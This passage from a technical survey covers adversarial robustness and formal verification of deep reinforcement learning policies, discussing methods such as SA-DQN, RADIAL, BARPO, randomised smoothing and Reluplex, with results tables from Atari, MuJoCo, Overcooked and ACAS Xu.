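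Changing a policy's surroundings requires no access to its input. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied this in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two characters put onions into pots, dish out the soup and serve it. One policy controlled both characters. Before each game, the experimenters made at most three small changes, each placing an onion or a dish on an empty counter or onions in an empty pot. They changed nothing after the game began, and every altered kitchen could arise in normal play.

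The input changes were either random or computed. The computed ones came from recording normal games and using the policy's gradients to estimate which changes would most reduce the probability of its usual actions. An attacker needs the policy, or a similar one, to compute the changes, but afterwards only has to enter the workplace, such as a kitchen, before work starts. Changes computed for one policy also reduced the performance of other policies more than random changes did.

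The table gives average scores for policies trained from the standard empty kitchen and for policies trained from varied starting kitchens, some altered in these ways.

| Kitchen | Standard: unchanged | Standard: random | Standard: computed | Varied: unchanged | Varied: random | Varied: computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 342 | 88 | 37 | 312 | 240 | 221 |
| Cross | 400 | 36 | 5 | 392 | 173 | 91 |
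| Double Rings | 325 | 54 | 39 | 304 | 176 | 154 |
| Double Counters | 305 | 30 | 9 | 331 | 151 | 88 |
| Matrix | 321 | 47 | 11 | 331 | 173 | 106 |
| Clear Division | 550 | 24 | 5 | 540 | 243 | 114 |

Random changes lowered the standard policies' scores by 74% to 96%. Wang and Liu observed that the objects seldom blocked the characters' usual routes, so in most cases the policy could have carried on as before. These policies receive an exact description of the kitchen instead of a picture, so neither a blurred image nor a misaligned camera can explain the failure.

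This is stronger evidence for natural disturbance than the Atari results, because things like a misplaced onion do happen in kitchens. It also confirms that training on varied conditions helps a great deal. With varied starting kitchens, the loss in score from random changes fell to between 23% and 56%, and scores in unchanged kitchens stayed about the same. Computed changes still lowered those policies' scores by 29% to 79%. Wang and Liu's own training method first teaches a policy to act in altered kitchens much as it did in the standard one, then continues with reinforcement learning. It raised scores under random changes in every kitchen, but computed changes still lowered those policies' scores by 47% to 72%.

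## Whether training can stabilise the boundary

The fourth premise is that neither training nor mathematical proof removes the problem. Early attempts to attack agents during training, so that they would learn to resist, did badly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) reports that a DQN agent trained on Pong with half its frames under attack averaged 10.1 points on undisturbed screens, compared with 21 after standard training. It still lost every game 21–0 under attack. In the one-legged Hopper task, a PPO policy trained with attacks on half its steps scored only 174 when undisturbed, against 3168 after standard training. A likely reason is that an agent's own actions determine what it sees next, so an agent that keeps falling over under attack gets little experience of walking.

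Later methods let the agent play undisturbed and add a term to the training loss that penalises bad responses to perturbed observations.

### Penalising switched actions

SA-DQN, which the 2020 paper introduced for Q-networks, starts from the set B(s) of observations that an adversary may show the agent in state s. Its penalty is

R = Σ max{ max [Q(ŝ, b) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The sum runs over a batch of past states s, and a* is the network's preferred action on the undisturbed s. The inner maximum, taken over every ŝ in B(s) and every other action b, is the largest lead that any permitted perturbation can give another action over a*. If it is positive, some permitted perturbation switches the action, and training reduces the lead. Once a* stays ahead by at least c, a small positive constant, under every permitted perturbation, the penalty cannot fall further.

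Suppose a network gives Up a value of 1.0 and Down 0.6, and the worst permitted perturbation lowers Up by 0.2 and raises Down by 0.3. Down then leads 0.9 to 0.8, so the penalty is 0.1. If c is 0.05, the penalty keeps falling until Up leads by 0.05 under the worst perturbation.

A program cannot check every perturbed state ŝ. It can search for the worst one with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and pulls the result back inside the limit, but this search may miss it. It can also calculate an upper bound on the inner maximum, though the bound may be far too high. In Pong, an SA-DQN policy trained with the PGD search won every game 21–0 under a PGD attack, yet the upper-bound calculation could not guarantee for any of its actions that perturbations within the limit would leave the action unchanged.

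The penalty also treats a* as the correct action. If the network prefers the wrong action in some state, SA-DQN makes that mistake more stable.

The 2020 paper justifies penalties of this kind with a bound. The strongest adversary can lower the expected return from any state by at most αD, where D is the largest change in the action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause, on the scale from 0 to 1 that Schaul and colleagues used for churn. The constant is

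α = 2 (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) r_max

where r_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times r_max, although no return can lie outside the range from −100 to 100 times r_max. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.01. For a Q-network D is either 0 or 1, so the bound helps only if no permitted perturbation switches any action in any state. It is a reason to aim for stable actions, but it does not promise that getting halfway there reduces the damage.

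### Weighting the penalty by the cost of a switch

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces RADIAL, a method whose penalty also depends on how much expected return a switch of action would lose. RADIAL first computes an upper and a lower bound on each Q-value over all perturbations up to ε, by passing ranges instead of numbers through the network. If a unit computes 2x − 3y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. This is fast, but it ignores how a unit's inputs depend on each other, so the ranges tend to become wider than necessary.

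For the action a taken in state s, the penalty is

L = Σ g(b) · max(0, Q_upper(b) − Q_lower(a) + ½ g(b))

where the sum is over the other actions b, and g(b) is the amount by which a is better than b on the undisturbed input, or zero if it is not better. RADIAL adds this to the ordinary loss, with a weight that sets the balance between them.

With the same numbers as before, Up is worth at least 0.8 under perturbation and Down at most 0.9. The gap g is 0.4, so the penalty is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.12. Now suppose Up is worth 0.62 and Down 0.60, and the perturbation shifts them by the same amounts as before, to 0.42 and 0.90. The ranges overlap much more, but the penalty is only 0.02 × (0.90 − 0.42 + 0.01), or about 0.01. SA-DQN would reverse the order, with a penalty of 0.1 for the harmful switch and 0.48 for the nearly harmless one.

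However, RADIAL takes g from the network's values, so it can miss a decision whose importance the network has not learned, as can Huang and colleagues' test for critical states. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) builds on this version of the penalty because it worked better in practice than a stricter one that bounds the whole training loss.

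Oikarinen and colleagues trained policies to withstand changes of 1/255 per pixel, which is one grey level, and tested them with a PGD attack on every frame. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| Game | Training | Undisturbed | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.9 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| Pong | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
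| BankHeist | Standard | 1326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1238 | 1237 | 1213 | 1130 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL | 1350 | 1350 | 1348 | 1183 |
| RoadRunner | Standard | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

Training prevents most of the harm from this attack when the changes are the size it was designed for, and RADIAL does so without lowering scores in undisturbed play. Protection against larger changes is less predictable. In Pong, SA-DQN won every game with changes of three grey levels but lost almost every point with changes of five.

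The benefit also extends to levels not seen in training. In games with computer-generated levels, Oikarinen and colleagues trained policies on 200 levels and tested them on new ones. In Fruitbot, pixel changes of 5/255 cut the standard policy's score on new levels from 26.1 to 8.5, but the RADIAL policy's only from 26.1 to 25.8. In Jumper, however, the RADIAL policy scored lower than the standard one on undisturbed training levels, at 6.6 compared with 8.7.

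### Whether the best policy can also be the most robust

Such trade-offs might be unavoidable if the policy that plays best undisturbed cannot also be best under attack. The 2020 paper proved that in some tasks no policy is optimal under attack, meaning none achieves the highest possible worst-case return from every state. Its example has three states, but an example with two is enough to show why.

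Suppose an episode lasts one move. In state A, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, and in state B the rewards are reversed. The adversary can make either state look like the other. Let p and q be the probabilities that the policy goes left when it sees A and B respectively. In the worst case, the policy earns min(p, q) in state A and 1 − max(p, q) in state B. Always going left earns 1 in A but 0 in B, and always going right does the reverse, so an optimal policy would have to earn 1 in both, which is impossible. The policy that is best without an adversary, left on A and right on B, earns 0 in both. Tossing a coin earns ½ in each, so acting at random can be better here than any fixed rule, which is never true in an ordinary decision process.

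If engineers know how often each state comes up, they can still make a sensible choice by looking for the policy with the best worst-case return on average across states.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by restricting the adversary. They allow only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged:

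B*(s) = { ŝ in B(s) : argmax Q*(ŝ, a) = argmax Q*(s, a) }

where Q* gives the true values. Under this condition they prove that an optimal robust policy exists and is the same as the ordinary optimal policy. The reason is simple. The ordinary optimum takes the same action on ŝ as on s, so the adversary cannot lower its return, and no policy can earn more under attack than the best policy earns without one. Both theorems are correct, and the dispute is over how often the condition holds.

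The condition excludes exactly the cases where two situations look alike but call for different actions, such as A and B. Li and colleagues argue that such cases are rare because they occur only within ε of a tie or a sudden jump in the true values. They estimate the share of states affected at about ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions of the state space, which would be right if ties occurred only at isolated points. But if the values vary smoothly, and left is the best action in one region and right is the best in the region next to it, the ties form a continuous surface between the two. The share then shrinks only in proportion to ε. In a unit square with a boundary down the middle, 2% of the states are within 0.01 of the boundary, while ε^d would give 0.01%.

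States near a boundary can also come up far more often than they would if all states were equally likely. A good Pong player keeps the paddle level with the ball, where moving up and moving down are about equally good. A single wrong move there does little harm, but an adversary that plans ahead can cause many of them in sequence.

The condition is most plausible for tiny changes to pixels, since a change of one grey level will rarely hide where the ball is. It fails in the grid world of Zhang and colleagues, where misreporting the agent's position by one cell could change which move was correct. The walking tasks are less clear, because the perturbations distort every joint reading, and a small error in a torso's angle may well require a different force. In Li and colleagues' experiment on four Atari games, their robust policies scored about the same with and without a PGD attack. This result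 fits their theory, but the experiment did not include tasks like the grid world or walking, where the condition is harder to meet.

If the ordinary optimum is robust, it is puzzling that standard training, which aims for it, produces such fragile policies. Li and colleagues attribute this to standard training reducing the average error in Q, which can be small even when the error has narrow spikes. Suppose states are laid out along a line of length 1, with a spike of width 0.00001 every 0.01 where the network picks the wrong action. The network is wrong in only 0.1% of states, but every state is within 0.005 of a mistake. Li and colleagues prove that in some tasks the average error can be arbitrarily small while almost every state has a mistake nearby. If the largest error is small, only states close to a true boundary remain at risk, so their training method aims to reduce an approximation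 of the largest error. The proof shows that spiky networks are possible but doesn't show that training tends to produce them. If it does, that would explain why policies that score well and withstand noise can fail under attack.

### Training against the strongest adversary

In a December 2025 study of walking policies, Li and colleagues tested how far theory and practice agree. Besides the standard policies discussed earlier, they trained others purely to maximise return against the strongest adversary. In Ant, this raised the return under the worst of six attacks from −3107 to 1648, but lowered the undisturbed return from 5381 to 1709. The worst attack reduced the robust policy's return by only 61 because that return was already low without any attack.

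Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a fraction q of episodes come under the worst attack and the rest are undisturbed, the standard policy averages 5381 − 8488q and the robust one 1709 − 61q. The robust policy has the higher average only if q is above about 0.44. Few machines are attacked that often, though someone who has to avoid the worst outcome might still prefer the robust policy despite its lower average.

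Li and colleagues explain the fall in undisturbed return by comparing training to climbing a hill. Each setting of the network's weights is a point on a map, and the height is the return. If the height is instead the worst-case return, fragile policies drop a long way and robust ones hardly at all, which leaves deep valleys between the robust policies. Training only moves uphill, so it stops at a nearby peak even if that peak is low. In a toy task with two states, about a third of the starting policies ended up on a low peak. The same thing plausibly happens in large networks, though nobody can map their terrain completely.

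The proposed remedy, BARPO, trains the policy against a weaker adversary. At each step, this adversary picks the permitted perturbation that changes the policy's action probabilities the most, regardless of the effect on return. This kind of perturbation can be a weak attack, and it left the standard Walker2d policy with 97% of its return. Training against it still seems to work better than training against the strongest adversary, because it leaves the optimisation landscape smoother. BARPO also includes the ordinary objective of maximising return without perturbations.

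The table compares BARPO with the other methods. SA-PPO and RADIAL here are the versions for continuous actions, and WocaR, from 2022, estimates worst-case values during training. Each cell gives the undisturbed return, then the return under the worst of the six attacks. Li and colleagues trained 17 policies with each of the three established robust methods (SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR) and reported each method's median performance.

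| Task | Standard | Strongest adversary | SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3518 / 1286 | 3254 / 993 | 3629 / 1171 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4875 / 997 | 2531 / 426 | 4226 / 1064 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 4780 / 1443 | 4739 / 1327 | 4723 / 2270 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 5367 / 2355 | 4358 / 2364 | 4069 / 1830 | 5024 / 2825 |

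BARPO's undisturbed return is at most 7% below the standard policy's, and its worst-case return is the highest in all four tasks. In Ant, its average return is higher than the standard policy's once about 6% of episodes come under the worst attack. The older SA-PPO also kept nearly all of its undisturbed return in Ant, so the fall to 1709 comes from training only against the strongest adversary, not from robust training in general. When Li and colleagues mixed the ordinary objective into that training, the undisturbed return in Ant rose to about the standard policy's level, but the worst-case return was less than half of BARPO's.

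Even so, the worst attack still costs the BARPO policies between 34% and 64% of their return. On these tasks training has greatly reduced the problem without removing it. (The condition under which the best policy is also fully robust may not hold at these perturbation sizes, in which case some of the remaining loss is unavoidable.)

The rankings also depend on who runs the training. RADIAL's undisturbed return in Walker2d is 2531 in this comparison, but Oikarinen and colleagues reported 5252, using more training than earlier work and a larger training perturbation. Anyone choosing a method for a real machine would have to repeat the comparison on that machine's task.

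### How weak attacks flatter a defence

When one attack fails, another may still succeed, and a policy's true worst-case return is often much lower than the return measured under a single attack. With SA-PPO in Walker2d, the return fell by only 1%, to 4833, under the attack that changes the action as much as possible, but it fell to 3356 under a learned adversary and to 997 under the strongest attack.

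Some attacks fail for reasons unrelated to the policy's stability. One common attack follows the gradient of a value estimate the agent learned during training. If that estimate is poor, the gradient points in a useless direction. In the 2020 paper, such an attack lowered the return of an undefended Walker2d policy only from 4620 to 4589. When the attack followed a newly trained value estimate instead, the return fell to 914.

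PGD is a better attack, but it is usually optimised only to change the policy's action, whether or not the new action is worse. Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that it sometimes raised the score slightly, and took this as a sign that the attack is weak. Surviving PGD does not prove that a defence had any effect, because an undefended policy can survive it. A policy trained with A3C, which learns action probabilities instead of Q-values, won every Pong game under PGD at 3/255 without any robust training.

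"Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss" proposes a greedy worst-case test that does not rely on finding an attack. At each step, the test uses bounds on the network's outputs to list every action that a perturbation might make the agent prefer, then forces the agent to take the one with the lowest value. With perturbations of up to 1/255, the A3C policy lost every Pong game 21–0. In RoadRunner, the SA-DQN policy that had scored 44,300 under PGD attack scored 0 on this test, while the RADIAL policy scored 45,770.

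The test probably exaggerates the difference. Loose bounds add actions to the list that no real perturbation can cause, so a score of 0 does not prove that a ruinous attack exists. RADIAL also has an advantage because it trains the network to keep these bounds tight. But a high score on this test is stronger evidence than a high score under PGD, since the list includes every action that a perturbation could produce.

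The same problem has a long history in image classification, where researchers broke 13 published defences with better attacks, as Oikarinen and colleagues recall. It also occurred in Go, where each repaired program resisted the old adversary but lost to a new one. A fair test of a robust policy therefore includes an adversary trained from scratch against the finished policy. The comparison of BARPO with other methods included such an adversary, which is a good reason to trust its figures more than most earlier ones. The figures may still be somewhat optimistic, because He and colleagues reported a slightly stronger attack in 2026.

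### Whether the weakness moves elsewhere

Korkmaz has argued in several papers that robust training moves the sensitivity elsewhere instead of removing it. The experiments test policies trained with SA-DDQN (SA-DQN applied to Double DQN), and one paper also tests policies trained with RADIAL.

In the paper on shared adversarial features, Korkmaz computed directions on standard policies and added them to the observations of SA-DDQN policies, which are trained to be robust. The table gives the impact on the SA-DDQN policies.

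| Game the robust policy plays | Random noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

These are large losses for policies that were supposed to be robust, and the attacker did not need access to them. But the perturbations may be outside the range that SA-DDQN trains for. Korkmaz fixed their Euclidean length, while SA-DDQN limits the change to each pixel. Changing all 28,224 inputs by one grey level gives a Euclidean length of 0.66, but a perturbation of the same length could instead change a single input by 168 grey levels. Oikarinen and colleagues tested an SA-DQN policy for Pong and found that every action it took was guaranteed to stay the same if no pixel changed by more than one grey level. If Korkmaz's policy was similar, the direction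 that made it lose every point must have changed some pixels by more than one grey level. The result would then show that the training protects against only a narrow range of perturbations, not that it fails within that range.

In 2024 Korkmaz used the gradient method described earlier to examine where and when SA-DDQN policies are sensitive. The most sensitive pixels were more tightly clustered than in standard policies and appeared in different parts of the screen. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of the gradient also varied much more over time, with sharp spikes. A policy like this could be stable on average but very unstable at a few moments, which would be worrying if those moments were critical.

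The experiment does not show whether they were, because it measured gradients and not return. The gradients were also standardised, so the plots show how unevenly sensitivity is spread over time but not whether its overall level fell. The findings are also in some tension with the earlier paper. If robust training moves the sensitive directions to different pixels, it is surprising that directions from standard policies still work so well. Both can be true if a robust policy keeps some old sensitive directions and gains new, stronger ones, but neither paper tests this.

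The evidence on natural changes is the most relevant to policies that face no attacker. In 2023 Korkmaz applied the same six changes to the picture as before to policies with robust and standard training. The impacts were:

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: standard | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
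| Compression artifacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These results are mixed. Most of the changes ruined every policy's performance, so they cannot show which kind of training is better. The clearest difference, under blur in BankHeist, favours robust training. The SA-DDQN policy lost 0.003 of its achievable score, while the standard policy lost 0.983. Robust training did not help with shifts or rotations, but the table does not show that it made policies more fragile.

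That claim rests on a further test in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes. Robustly trained policies did worse than standard ones across a wide range of settings. Adding between 3.1 and 20 grey levels of brightness made the robust policy collapse, with an impact close to 1, but had a negligible effect on the standard policy. This is serious because lighting changes of that size are common wherever cameras are used.

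It also raises doubts about the attack results. A 5/255 limit allows an attack to brighten every pixel by five grey levels, yet PGD at that limit lowered an SA-DQN policy's score in BankHeist by only 9%. The discrepancy may arise because the two tests used separately trained policies and possibly different games. But PGD, which searches for complicated patterns, may also have missed a simple, harmful change in brightness.

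Korkmaz suggests that robust training protects against fine-grained patterns, the main component of computed attacks, at the expense of protection against broad changes such as brightness. The SA-DDQN result under blur fits this, since blur mainly removes fine detail. But RADIAL trains against the same kind of perturbation, and its BankHeist policy lost 0.985 under the same blur.

The two methods date from 2020 and 2021, and their training covered only small independent changes to pixels. Oikarinen and colleagues state this limit, list brightness and contrast as future work, and warn that non-experts may read too much into the word "robustness". BARPO's published tests do not cover natural changes to images either. In the simulated kitchens, training on varied starting conditions greatly reduced the damage from misplaced objects, so training on varied brightness might well reduce this weakness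 too. Developers would have to include each kind of change they expect in use, and test the policy on the ones they left out.

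## What can be proved about a trained policy

The best robust training in the previous section still let an attacker take a third or more of a policy's return, and a test against known attacks can miss a stronger one. A proof avoids the problem of missed attacks, because it covers every perturbation in a stated set, including ones nobody has tried. But a "verified" policy can come with any of three quite different guarantees:

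- An action certificate guarantees that no perturbation in the set changes the action the policy picks in one particular state.
- A return certificate guarantees that the return over an episode, usually its average, stays above a stated amount.
- A safety proof guarantees that the controlled system never enters a stated set of unsafe states, such as a collision.

An action certificate requires only the network. The other two also depend on how the environment responds to the policy, so they require many trial runs or a mathematical model of the system.

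### Interval bounds on a small network

The bound g/(2L) already certifies the policy's action, but it is often very conservative. Interval bound propagation instead passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer, as RADIAL does during training.

An invented network decides whether a car should brake or coast. Its inputs are the distance to the car ahead, x₁, and the closing speed, x₂, both scaled from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, each of which outputs zero when the sum it computes from the inputs is negative. The table shows the network's values at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and their ranges when each input may be off by up to 0.05 or 0.1.

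| Quantity | Formula | No error | Error up to 0.05 | Error up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Q(brake) | h₁ | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Q(coast) | 0.5 h₁ + h₂ | 0.7 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

With errors up to 0.05, braking is worth at least 0.9 and coasting at most 0.85, so the car certainly brakes. With errors up to 0.1, the two ranges overlap and the method cannot certify the decision, even though it is safe. In the worst case, where x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, braking is still worth 1.0 and coasting 0.9.

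The method fails because it treats the two values as independent. Braking is worth 0.8 only if h₁ is 0.8, and coasting is worth 1.0 only if h₁ is 1.2. The true margin is 0.15, but this calculation certifies the decision only for errors below 0.06.

One remedy is to bound braking's lead, 0.5 h₁ − h₂, directly, which raises the limit to 0.10. Another is to cut the square of possible inputs into quarters and bound the lead in each. The lower bounds are then 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, all positive, which certifies the decision for errors up to 0.1. But halving the range of every input gives 2ⁿ pieces for n inputs, far too many for the 28,224 inputs of a DQN. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) also mentions CROWN, which bounds each output by linear functions of the inputs. CROWN keeps track of much of the dependence that plain intervals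 lose, and here it would find the exact worst-case lead of 0.1.

A failed certificate is therefore weak evidence that a policy is unsafe. The calculation in the previous section could not certify any action of an SA-DQN policy that won every Pong game under attack, possibly because the bounds were loose.

### Smoothing a policy with noise

Randomised smoothing can handle large networks because it treats the network as a black box. It replaces each Q(s, a) by its average over many copies of s with random Gaussian noise added. A spike much narrower than the noise has little effect on the average, so the smoothed values can't change abruptly. If the values lie between V_min and V_max, *CROP* proves that no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

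r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can change the smoothed policy's action. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and q₁ and q₂ are the two highest smoothed values, rescaled so that V_min becomes 0 and V_max becomes 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

With q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, r is 0.05 × 0.84, or 0.042. Spread evenly over 28,224 inputs, that allows each to change by 0.00025, about a sixteenth of a grey level. More noise increases σ/2 but also brings the values closer together, and the policy may play worse. In *CROP*'s tests, Freeway policies tolerated noise of up to σ = 1.0, while in Pong a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the training methods.

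The guarantee applies to the smoothed policy, so an operator has to deploy that version. It also holds only with a stated confidence, because it relies on averages estimated from a finite sample.

### From one decision to a whole episode

If every state along an episode has a certified radius larger than the perturbation, and the environment is deterministic, no action changes and the return stays the same. But if a perturbation can change even one action, the episode may continue through states that nobody has certified.

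*CROP* uses a search to certify a lower bound on a policy's return. At each state, the program lists every action that a perturbation of the given size could cause and follows each one. The lowest return it finds is the certified bound. The search works only in deterministic games, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. With two possible actions at 30 states along each path, there are about a billion paths, although the program can prune some of them. In Pong, the search certified a return above zero only for small perturbations.

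The alternative is to smooth the whole episode by adding fresh noise to every observation. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) shows why the standard proof for a single input doesn't apply to a whole episode. That proof compares two bell curves of the same shape, one centred on the clean input and one on the perturbed input, a fixed distance apart. In an episode, the agent's first action can reveal roughly what noise was added to its first observation. An attacker can use this to decide how to perturb the second observation, for instance by perturbing it only when the first step went well for the agent. The perturbed observations then no longer form a shifted copy of the original bell curve.

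Kumar and colleagues prove that a bound of the same form nevertheless holds. Suppose the smoothed policy reaches some target return with probability p when undisturbed. Let B be the attacker's budget, meaning the Euclidean length of all the perturbations in the episode taken together. Under attack, the policy still reaches the target with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

For p = 0.95, this probability is 0.74 when B equals σ and 0.36 when B is twice σ. Applying the formula to every possible target gives a bound on the average return. No better bound is possible without assumptions about the task, because in one artificial single-step game an attacker can lower the probability to exactly the value the formula gives.

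One test of smoothed policies used a version of Pong that ends after one point, typically about 100 steps. Over a range of attack budgets, the smoothed policy's guaranteed return against any attacker within the budget was higher than an undefended policy's return under an actual attack. Smoothed policies also did much better under attack than the guaranteed minimum, which could be because the guarantee is loose or because the attack is weak.

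The budgets are small, however. Brightening every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by one grey level is a perturbation of length 0.33, or 3.3 over 100 frames. To guarantee that a policy that wins 95% of undisturbed points would still win at least half under the 100-frame change, σ would have to be about 2, which is twice the range from black to white. The certificate became useless for a full game of Pong because it allows for a game in which a single perturbation ruins all later rewards, whereas each point in Pong is nearly a fresh start.

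### Keeping a system out of unsafe states

Reachability analysis can prove that a system is safe for a given number of steps. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the policy's actions over that set, and uses a model of the system to bound the next set of states, repeating this for each step. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for those steps.

Loose bounds are more damaging here because they compound. Suppose a cart is at position x, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and at each step the policy moves it by −0.5x. The first step halves its position, so it ends up between 0.2 and 0.3. Plain interval arithmetic calculates that the move is between −0.3 and −0.2, then adds this to the old range while ignoring that the move depends on x, which gives a position between 0.1 and 0.4. At each step the calculated range becomes 1.5 times as wide, while the true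 range halves. After ten steps the calculated range is about 11.5 wide and the true one about 0.0002. Practical tools therefore try to track how the action depends on the state.

To prove that a policy is safe over an unlimited number of steps, engineers can train a second network to mark a set of states as safe. They then have to prove that no marked state breaks the safety rule and that the policy always takes the system from one marked state to another. A system that starts in a marked state can then never leave the set. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes nine control tasks of this type among the problems set for that year's verification programs. The states have between two and six dimensions, and the proof has to cover an entire bounded state space.

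### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known attempt to prove properties of neural networks for a safety-critical machine concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified aircraft hardware. They then trained neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes to reproduce the table. Earlier systems of this kind were tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that such tests cannot rule out faults between the tested points.

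The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The prototype selects the advisory with the lowest score.

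Each network has 300 hidden units that output either zero or their input. If we knew which units output zero, the problem would be linear and standard software could solve it quickly, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, searches for an input that violates a given property. It temporarily allows units to have outputs that don't match their inputs, corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when corrections keep failing. For each property it settled, the maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested, was 69 or less. If the search rules out every case, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

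| Situation | Property | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Never advises "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Never advises "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
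| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advises strong right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away | Advises "clear" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation | Never advises a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation, last advice weak left | Advises "clear" or weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Intruder near, last advice weak right | Advises strong left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
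| 10. Intruder far away | Advises "clear" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 cases, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. The refutation of property 8 exposed a real fault: for one input, the network's output did not match the table. The developers planned to retrain that network. The 35 refutations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable, which shows that a refutation can mean the property was badly chosen. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may score "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away.

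The proofs are also narrower than they appear in the table. Property 3 covers cases where the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and the aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. They would meet in less than a second, during which a strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees. The proof therefore rules out an absurd answer in a situation where even good advice would hardly help.

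Katz and colleagues also computed action certificates around five arbitrary inputs of one network. At one input, a perturbation of 0.05 could change the advice. At another, they proved that the advice would stay the same under a perturbation of 0.1. None of these results shows that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, so none is a safety proof. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

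### Speed and size of current tools

Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each of its 41 proofs of property 1. The 2025 competition gave each program 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. Across the 16 problem sets of the main track, it proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Engineers can now run such checks in commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example available since the company's first 2026 software release.

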